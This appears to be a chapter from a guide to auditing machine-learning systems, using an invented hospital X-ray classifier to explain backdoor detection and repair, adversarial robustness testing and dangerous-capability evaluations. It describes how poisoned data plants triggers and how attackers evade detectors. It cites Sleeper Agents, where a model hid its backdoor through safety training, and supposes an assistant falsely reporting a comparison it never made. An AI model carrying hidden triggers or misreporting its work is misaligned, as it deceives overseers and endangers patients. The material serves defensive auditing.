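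An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. If the dataset is a list of web links, as LAION-5B is, anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace what it hosts. Checking downloads against recorded hashes would expose the swap, but not a page that was poisoned from the start.

### Filters for poisoned examples

Confident learning, the method for finding label errors described earlier, would probably miss the 500 altered scans, even though their labels are wrong. With the archive split into four parts, each model would train on about 375 of the poisoned scans and learn to associate the square with the label "normal". It would then predict "normal" for the other 125, matching their false labels. Searching for near-duplicates would not help either, unless the attacker had copied the same text or image many times.

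The paper *Poison Frogs!* showed that attackers can poison an image classifier with pictures that look normal and have correct labels. Other attacks change only the labels and use something already in the images, such as a red car, as the trigger. In a study of poisoned human preference data for language models, simple filters for unusual examples failed to stop the attack.

A method called STRIP looks for triggers strong enough to control the classifier's answer even when the input is blended with others. To check a suspicious scan, the auditor might blend it with each of 50 scans of collapsed lungs and run the mixtures through the trained classifier. If the scan is clean, the answers should vary because the other lungs show through. If it has the white square, the classifier may answer "normal" all 50 times. For text, a related method hides random words and looks for sharp changes in the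 answer, which may mean that the hidden words included the trigger.

STRIP was designed to check inputs to a model in use, but an auditor could also run it on archived scans. It assumes that the trigger still works after blending, so an attacker could evade it with a faint pattern that blending destroys. It also requires the training data, which a buyer often cannot see. TrojAI therefore focused on methods that inspect the finished model.

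### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model's parameters. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a reference set of similar models, some clean and some with known backdoors. The usual steps are:

1. Summarise the weights of every reference model as a list of numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer.
2. Train a classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones using those numbers.
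3. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

One TrojAI team detected backdoors directly from a model's weights. It picked the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and fitted a linear classifier to those. On image classifiers from September 2022, the method's ROC-AUC was 0.99.

Another team's method shows why such traces exist. If a trigger works on any image, the target answer has to accept a far wider range of inputs than the other answers do, and its weights in the model's last layer tend to add up to an unusually large total. Suppose the vendor also sells a classifier for five diagnoses, whose totals are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. A standard test for outliers, Dixon's Q, divides the gap between the largest value and its neighbour by the full range:

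*Q* = (3.0 − 1.2) ÷ (3.0 − 0.9) = 0.86

With five values, a result above about 0.71 is suspicious at the usual 5% level. The test can work without reference models, although they help to set the threshold. It does not work for the hospital's own classifier, which has only two possible answers, because neither of two values can be an outlier.

The order of a model's neurons (its basic computing units) complicates methods that compare individual weights. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves the weights to different places without changing the model's behaviour. Sorting each block of weights by size removes this problem. For models trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for one group of image classifiers that the researchers had adapted from existing models, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80. Those models probably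 still had their neurons in much the same order, so sorting discarded useful information.

Once the reference set exists, scanning can be fast. One team's program took about ten minutes to check all the models in a malware-detection test, though it needed 34 hours for a set of object detectors, from which it extracted many more numbers. The reference set is harder to obtain. The linear method was trained on 120 to 288 models in most of its tests, and a hospital is unlikely to have even a dozen X-ray classifiers with known backdoors.

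Detection accuracy also falls as models grow, because a backdoor in a large model can consist of many tiny weight changes. An attacker who knows the method can adjust the weights to avoid detection. The method also produces only a score and does not identify the trigger, so the vendor can dispute the result and the hospital has no way to prove who is right.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that forces the model to give one particular answer. It needs the model's weights and a few clean inputs, but it can work without a reference set. For images, the search usually looks for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

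Altered scan = (1 − *m*) × original scan + *m* × *p*

The auditor picks a target answer and starts from a random pattern and mask. The program then repeatedly adjusts both to reduce the model's average loss, computed with the target as the correct answer, plus a penalty for the size of the mask. It uses gradients to determine which way to change each pixel. The auditor repeats the search for every possible answer and compares the sizes of the resulting masks.

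An auditor can look for the smallest patch that forces a scan classifier to give each of its five diagnoses. The patch might cover 850 to 1,100 pixels for four of them but only 30 for "normal". A patch that small suggests a backdoor. The auditor can then paste it onto new scans and measure how often the classifier answers "normal", a result that the vendor and the hospital can both check.

The search takes computing time and must be repeated for every suspect model. If a trigger affects only one kind of input, the auditor may have to search every pair of original and target answers, and a model with 1,000 answers has 999,000 such pairs. The K-Arm method saves time by focusing mostly on the answers whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every answer in full.

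Object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, are even harder to scan. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by first choosing the most likely pairs and then focusing on the parts of the picture where the search was making progress.

In three of TrojAI's image tests, Reese and colleagues give ROC-AUC scores for both approaches:

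| Test | Weight analysis (linear) | Trigger inversion (best listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The August 2022 test used one dataset and two model designs, so the reference models closely resembled the suspects. In February 2023 the datasets and designs varied, and the linear method did little better than guessing. Another form of weight analysis, based on summary statistics, reached 0.75. A hospital checking an unfamiliar model is closer to the February 2023 case, so trigger inversion looks like the better choice.

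Trigger inversion can fail when the trigger is not a small, fixed pattern, for example when it is a colour filter over the whole image or when several triggers lead to the same answer. Some backdoors in models that take both pictures and text need a trigger in each. A search designed for these two-part triggers raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist inversion. GRASP, an attack built by TrojAI researchers, changes how the model responds near the trigger so that following the gradient no longer leads to it.

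### Searching for triggers in language models

Text is harder to search than images because a program can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but can't gradually turn "lung" into "heart". The PICCOLO method avoids this problem by treating an unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the proportions. It scored a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 text models.

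For models that generate text, the BAIT method searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Training on a fixed sentence makes each word a strong cue for the next. BAIT takes ordinary prompts, tries each word or part of a word in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and checks whether the same continuation follows with high probability whatever the prompt. In its developers' experiments, it averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. It also scored a perfect 1.00 on TrojAI's test of language models, which included only 12 models.

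Yet Reese and colleagues also call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. This is consistent with the test results, because the backdoors in the test produced fixed sentences, which BAIT is designed to detect. A backdoor that inserts security holes into code might never produce the same text twice. BAIT could also raise false alarms on the hospital's assistant, because normal reports are so alike.

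### Natural trojans and false alarms

A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. TrojAI researchers use the term "natural trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and that someone could exploit. For example, a model trained on aerial photographs of schools and military bases may learn that a football pitch means a school, because bases rarely have one. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a pitch.

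The hospital's classifier might have learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. An auditor can test for this by comparing its error rates on collapsed lungs with and without a drain. Suppose the classifier misses 6 of 200 collapsed lungs in scans with a drain and 40 of 200 in scans without one. The gap between 3% and 20% is more than five times its standard error, too large to be chance. The classifier would be doing worse on untreated patients, who most need it to work, but the auditor would still have to rule out other differences between the groups, such as the size of the collapse, before attributing the gap to the drains.

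Reese and colleagues tried this kind of test on a model that classifies satellite images. Its error rate on military sites differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. They tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the result, but the gap was over 14 standard errors, so the search alone is unlikely to explain it. The hour itself may not be the cause, since pictures taken then could come from different places than the others.

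Natural trojans produce false alarms because trigger inversion looks for any small change that forces an answer, whether or not anyone planted it. In a test on traffic-sign classifiers, Reese and colleagues searched for small patches in both clean and backdoored models. Planted triggers worked almost always, while none of the patches they found worked more than 80% of the time, except those that had rediscovered a planted trigger. The gap is less clear in an audit, where the auditor sees only the reconstructed trigger, which is often imperfect. The ODSCAN paper reports that natural patches could work more than 50% of the time in object detectors, and that reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time. No cut-off on the success rate would separate the two, so ODSCAN also considers how confident the model is.

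Ex-Ray compares the internal features a patch activates with those that normally distinguish two classes. If a patch makes the model classify a cat as a dog by activating the same features that distinguish real dogs from real cats, Ex-Ray treats it as natural rather than a planted backdoor. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41% and another by 25%. An auditor should still report the natural patches Ex-Ray discards, because an attacker can use them too.

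Natural trojans may not explain most false alarms. In most of TrojAI's first 12 tests, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged 4–14% of the clean models. The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes), but Ex-Ray's developers say natural triggers are most common in models without such training. Reese and colleagues did not establish whether the misjudged models contained natural trojans. Their chapter on natural trojans in language models examines models with planted backdoors, so it does not answer the question for language models either.

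False alarms matter more outside the laboratory because backdoors seem to be rare there. About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, whereas its detectors had found no coordinated attacks in models from public repositories by the time of the report. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of clean models, fewer than one in 100 flagged models will have a backdoor.

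### Repair and the fidelity score

If an auditor finds a backdoor, the owner may want to repair the model, since training a new one can be expensive. One approach is to prune the neurons that respond to the trigger. Another is to train the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present, which requires a good reconstruction of the trigger. In one experiment on text models, this retraining cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

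A third approach, SEAM, removes a backdoor without needing to know its trigger. It first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which erases both the backdoor and the model's ability to perform its intended task. It then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

A repair that destroys the model would also stop the attack, so TrojAI scored repairs on fidelity, which combines the two effects:

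Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.05, and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The first part is 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, and the second is 0.87/0.90, or 0.967. Multiplying them gives a fidelity of about 0.92. But quite different repairs of the same model can get that score:

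| Attack success after repair | Accuracy after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The hospital would not regard these repairs as equal, because the last one removes the backdoor but would raise the classifier's errors from 10 to 17 in every 100 scans. An audit report should therefore give both parts as well as their product.

The best results came from applying a method called PSMA to image classifiers. PSMA adds a second network that compares the classifier's internal signals on a new image with its signals on 300 reference images. The second network can reject a suspicious image or correct the signals so that the classifier labels the image correctly.

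| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in their text and 0.97 in their table. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it matches the table's other columns, which give scores of 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94. This calculation assumes that half of the models were clean and that the attacks and the models were both close to 100% successful before the repair.

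TrojAI sets the first part of the scoring formula to 1 for clean models, so a clean model left unchanged gets the maximum score. On a set of models that is half clean, leaving every model unchanged would score 0.50, and pruning scored only 0.52.

Language models did much worse. Their scores use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, instead of accuracy. The best fidelity was 0.52. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 models in the test were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best-scoring repair, the backdoors still worked about 66% of the time. The submission that weakened the backdoors most reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, the same as random guessing.

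### Why removal is not guaranteed

TrojAI's organisers could calculate fidelity because they had planted the triggers themselves. An auditor checking a real model has at best a reconstruction of the trigger. If the repaired classifier resists the reconstructed patch on 300 scans, the auditor can say that this patch now works less than 1% of the time on similar scans. The auditor still can't put a limit on how often the attacker's exact trigger, or a second trigger that the search missed, would work.

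Further training can even hide a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived standard safety training. When researchers searched for inputs that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to stop, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. It then behaved well on their test inputs but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

PSMA leaves the original weights unchanged, so its protection depends on the added network running every time. Its protection also depends on the reference images. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 18% of the time when those images resembled the model's usual inputs and 29% when they did not. Its developers trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and a hospital would need a similar collection of X-ray classifiers.

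Some researchers are working on repairs with mathematical guarantees, for example by adding random noise during training. These guarantees hold only under stated assumptions, such as a limit on how much the trigger changes the image, and an attacker can violate those assumptions. Training a replacement from scratch avoids leftover triggers, but the vendor would first have to find and remove the 500 poisoned scans. Otherwise the new classifier would probably learn the same backdoor from them.

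## Testing robustness to changed and hostile inputs

A classifier is robust if it keeps working when its inputs change. Every classifier fails under some changes. For example, none can find a collapsed lung in a completely black scan. So if the vendor of the hospital's classifier calls it "robust", an auditor can test that claim only once the vendor states which changes it covers.

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a testable claim has four parts: the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the result that counts as a pass. For example, the vendor might claim that version 2.1 flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults after an auditor adds random noise to the images with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

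These invented results could all be true of the same classifier:

| Change to the scans | Collapsed lungs flagged | Meets 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | Yes |
| Random noise of 10 grey levels | 92% | Yes |
| Taken on a portable machine | 73% | No |
| Worst possible change of up to 4 grey levels per pixel | 6% | No |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness, but someone still has to choose which input changes to test and what threshold counts as a pass. A vendor who tested only random noise could truthfully report a pass.

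### Choosing conditions and reporting the worst group

To test for distribution shift, the auditor lists the ways in which real use may differ from the original test, then collects or simulates inputs for each. At the hospital, the list might include scans from portable machines, scans of children and scans blurred by movement. Simulation takes little work, and the auditor can increase the blur until the detection rate falls below 90%, which shows how much blur the classifier can tolerate.

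When the hospital has real scans from portable machines, they are better evidence than darkened or greyed scans from a fixed machine, which imitate only part of the difference. Staff often use portable machines for patients who can't stand, and when a patient lies down, air that has escaped from a lung tends to collect at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see.

As with label quality, an overall score can hide a failure in one group:

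| Invented group | Collapsed lungs | Flagged | Detection rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, fixed machines | 160 | 150 | 94% | 89–97% |
| Adults, portable machines | 30 | 22 | 73% | 54–88% |
| Children | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| All | 200 | 182 | 91% | 86–95% |

The classifier passes overall but fails on portable machines, where even the top of the plausible range is below 90%. The perfect score for children is weak evidence because it comes from only ten cases.

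Looking for the worst group can also mislead an auditor. If the true detection rate were 93% in each of 20 groups of 30 collapsed lungs, the worst group's measured rate would typically be about 83% by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, or retest the worst one on new scans.

The auditor also needs to know whether rewording the input changes the answer of the hospital's report-writing assistant. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) includes metamorphic testing, which checks whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. If the auditor rewords a radiologist's notes, the assistant's conclusion should stay the same. If the auditor changes "left" to "right", the side in the report should change too. These tests work even when nobody knows the correct report, but an assistant that always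 writes "normal" would pass the rewording test.

### What Humanity's First Exam measured

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The Google team collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models.

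If *c* of a model's *n* answers to a question are correct, the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from them are all correct is:

C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With six answers and four draws, a question scores 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, and it estimates the chance of getting 16 correct answers out of 16. A model that gave one wrong answer in 24 would have a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family but a family score of 33%.

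| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models had the highest family scores, which averaged 86%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 19%.

The drop from the first column to the second comes partly from models changing their answers and partly from questions they always get wrong, since one such question is enough to fail a whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so it was very consistent, and most of its failures were on questions it always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and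 half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. An audit report should separate these two kinds of failure, because repeating a question can expose only the inconsistent answers.

Testing several versions of a question was useful. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers, so an auditor who used just one of them would have missed most of the problem.

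The benchmark also shows why group scores matter. Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a family score of 93% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but 48% on vision. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify all the wrong answers, and it classified 73% of them as mistakes in visual perception. More reasoning did little to help with vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its score by 42 points on the mathematical questions but by only 3 on vision.

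The team kept only questions that at least one of its trial models had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. It also does not show that the models are less reliable than people, because nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, but the team had already discarded those that fewer than three out of four people solved.

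### Searching for the worst input

Testing with random noise can miss failures that an attacker could cause by choosing the most harmful change. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and flags a scan if the total is above zero. If a scan's total is 1.5 and an attacker moves every pixel by 4 grey levels in the harmful direction, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 4/255, or 1.57, and the scan is no longer flagged. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only about 0.016.

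An auditor looks for such changes by solving an optimisation problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

Maximise *L*(*g*(*z*), *c*) over all valid images *z* with *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original scan, *c* its correct answer, *g* the classifier and *L* its loss. The distance *d* and limit *ε* define the permitted changes. For example, they might allow each pixel to change by at most 4 grey levels.

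The usual method, projected gradient descent, improves the altered scan in small steps:

*z*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*z*ₖ + *η*∇*L*(*z*ₖ))

As in trigger inversion, the gradient ∇*L* shows which way to change each pixel, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the result exceeds the limit, *P* moves it back within it. After perhaps 100 steps, the auditor checks whether the classifier's answer has changed.

When a search finds an altered scan that the classifier gets wrong, anyone can run that scan and confirm the failure. A search that finds none proves very little, because a better search might succeed. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack.

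### Why weak searches overstate robustness

A search can fail because its steps are too large or too small, or because it can't find a useful gradient. With the most common loss, the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. If the classifier gives the right answer a probability extremely close to 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the search with no direction.

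Croce and Hein showed this on a published defence whose gradients were almost all zero. They divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant, which changed its confidence but none of its answers. The same search then found many more failures. A developer could make a fragile classifier look robust by multiplying its scores by 1,000.

The two researchers combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack to make weak searches less likely. Two of the attacks adjust their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor could use it without access to the weights. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases,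 and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

When an auditor uses several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 30 of 100 scans and attack B fools it on a different 30. Accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who can try both.

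The same paper recommends adaptive attacks, which testers design after studying the finished defence. Many published defences have failed this test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, then found that seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference relied on obscuring the gradient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke another thirteen defences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks on them.

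Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Auditors can still use AutoAttack, which its creators offer as a minimum test. They should run it first and, if the classifier survives, have an expert attack its particular defence.

### Where the standard benchmarks stand

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defended image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of all 186 models in RobustBench's four main tracks with that of ordinary models. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

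| Images and permitted change | Defended models | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

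After years of research, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the first track correctly classifies 93.6% of small photographs when they are unaltered, but only 75.3% when an attacker may make changes that people barely notice.

Defended models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Comparing them with the best ordinary model exaggerates this loss, because the two often have different designs. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. About half of those comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. The losses were 4 to 14 points when only exact matches were included.

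The hospital would have to decide whether such a loss is worthwhile, since a defended classifier might miss more collapsed lungs every day to resist an attacker who may never appear. If only a few trusted staff can alter scans before they reach the classifier, controlling access to the archive may be a better use of money.

A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

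### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can rule out failures for every input change within a stated limit, including changes that no search has tried. Verification tools do this by calculating the range of values that each part of the network could take.

In a very small example, *x* is the change to one pixel and may be anywhere from −1 to 1. One neuron outputs *a*, which equals *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs *b*, which equals −*x* when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The classifier keeps its flag as long as this score stays above zero:

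Score = 1.5 − *a* − *b*

Both *a* and *b* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a quick calculation gives a lowest possible score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything, because *a* and *b* can never both be 1. The tool then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive, *b* is 0, and if *x* is negative, *a* is 0. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so no permitted change can remove the flag.

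Real tools combine the same two steps, which researchers call bound propagation and branch-and-bound. The number of cases makes this difficult. Splitting on 50 neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion, although good tools eliminate most of them early.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between these tools. Each problem has a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, scores nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN came first. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed failure only if the tool supplied an input that caused it. An auditor can check a claimed failure the same way, but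 has to trust the tool in order to accept a proof.

As of 2019, exact verification had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal signals. Tools now handle larger networks, but Kaulen and colleagues still call verification "an open problem". One tool, NNV, includes a method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Each of these proofs usually covers one image and slightly altered versions of it. If an auditor proves that the classifier's answer is stable on 1,000 test scans, the next patient's scan still has no guarantee unless the hospital verifies it too.

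### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size because it needs only their answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For each scan, a program would:

1. Make many copies and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation *σ*.
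2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Calculate how far someone could change the original scan without changing that answer.

If *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B that of the runner-up, the certified radius is:

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

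The proof is based on the most fragile classifier that could have produced those probabilities. For the hospital's two-answer classifier, changing the scan by a distance *d* could at worst reduce the share of copies with the original answer from 99% to Φ(2.33 − *d*/*σ*). This worst-case share is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1 and 50% at 1.16, beyond which the other answer could win. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

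The program has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the 3/*n* bound on undetected failures limits the radius. At 95% confidence and *σ* = 0.5:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on *p*_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1.37 |
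| 10,000 | 99.97% | 1.72 |

With a hundred times as much computation, the radius less than doubles. At 10,000 copies per scan, a hospital with 50,000 scans a year would have to run the classifier 500 million times.

### What the radius leaves out

The radius is a distance in pixel values, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. With a radius of 1, someone could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 grey levels each.

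Many ordinary changes are much larger by this measure. Brightening an entire scan of 224 by 224 pixels by two grey levels, which a radiologist might not notice, gives a distance of about 1.76, outside the radius of 1.16. A backdoor trigger made by turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white has a distance of 5. The greyer images from the portable machines are probably much further away. The certificate therefore gives no protection against any of these changes.

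A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier misses a collapsed lung, it can still receive a certificate for that wrong answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. Such attacks make larger changes than the theorem covers, so they don't disprove it.

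The noise reduces accuracy. A *σ* of 0.5 means a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels, which could easily hide the thin rim of air that marks a small collapse. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues used for a radius of 1 classified 57% of unaltered images correctly, and 37% were both correct and certified. At a radius of 3, the share that was both correct and certified fell to 12%.

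*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically too small to cover all the changes people can't see, and that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, scalability and practical robustness. For the hospital, tests on real portable scans would be more useful than a certificate.

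### What a robustness audit has to specify

Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a list of 44 "meta-requirements", which describe what any robustness audit should cover without prescribing a particular test. Applied to the hospital, the most important ones might produce a plan like this:

| What to specify | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System and its boundary | Version 2.1, both types of X-ray machine and the software that displays the flags |
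| Required behaviour | At least 90% of collapsed lungs flagged, and at most 5% of other scans |
| Changes to test | Portable machines, blur, and worst-case changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel |
| Exclusions and reasons | Children, because only ten suitable scans exist |
| Groups and amount of data | Results by machine and sex, with the number of scans in each group |
| Method and access | AutoAttack's version and settings, and full access to the weights |
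| Trade-offs | Accuracy on unaltered scans before and after adding a defence |
| Outside components | A cloud service that resizes scans, which the auditor could not inspect |
| When to test again | After a new model version, a new machine or a newly published attack |

To derive the list, two researchers screened 2,890 records, read 606 studies in full and kept 74. They grouped passages from those 74 into 43 requirements. They then surveyed 128 people who work on or study AI, and 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that the list left out components from outside suppliers, so the team added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

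The survey is weak evidence that the list of requirements is right. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and the team excluded 15 of them. Of the rest, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Between 72% and 88% of respondents agreed with each requirement, so the ratings hardly help an auditor with a limited budget decide what to leave out. It is also easy to agree that an audit "should" do something when agreeing has no consequences.

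The literature search may also have missed purely technical papers on attacks and proofs, because its search terms required words such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey". The team acknowledges that it has not yet tested the list in real audits. It could do so by giving two groups of auditors the same faulty system, letting only one group use the list, and comparing how many faults each finds.

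## Testing for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour

The hospital's report-writing assistant could pass every robustness test and still be dangerous. Someone might use it to plan an attack on the hospital's computer network. The assistant might also write that a lung looks the same as last year without having opened the earlier scan. Auditors test for these dangers differently because the first depends on what the model can do and the second on what it tends to do.

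A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get results. The auditor asks the model outright to do the dangerous task, gives it good tools and may use a version that doesn't refuse. One success proves the ability, but a failure may only mean that the auditor missed the right approach.

A propensity evaluation measures how often a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. The auditor gives the model ordinary tasks that offer a chance to misbehave and counts how often it does. Pressuring a hospital's AI assistant until it lies would show that it can lie, but not how often it would lie in normal use on the wards.

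Some safety scores measure neither dangerous capabilities nor deceptive behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of complying with a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons. This score measures how well the model's safeguards hold, not how useful its help would be.

### One capability evaluation, from threat to decision

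In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI agents could take over a simulated company network on their own. The threat is an attacker who leaves the skilled work to an agent. A complete takeover of the simulated network requires 32 steps.

Raising the agents' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. An auditor who tested only the smaller budget would have underestimated what a patient attacker could achieve.

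AISI scored each attempt by the number of steps completed. It estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack. The newest model in the study was from February 2026, and the best attempt by any model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Those steps would have taken the expert only about 6 hours, or 43% of the total time, so counting steps made the agent look closer to finishing than it was.

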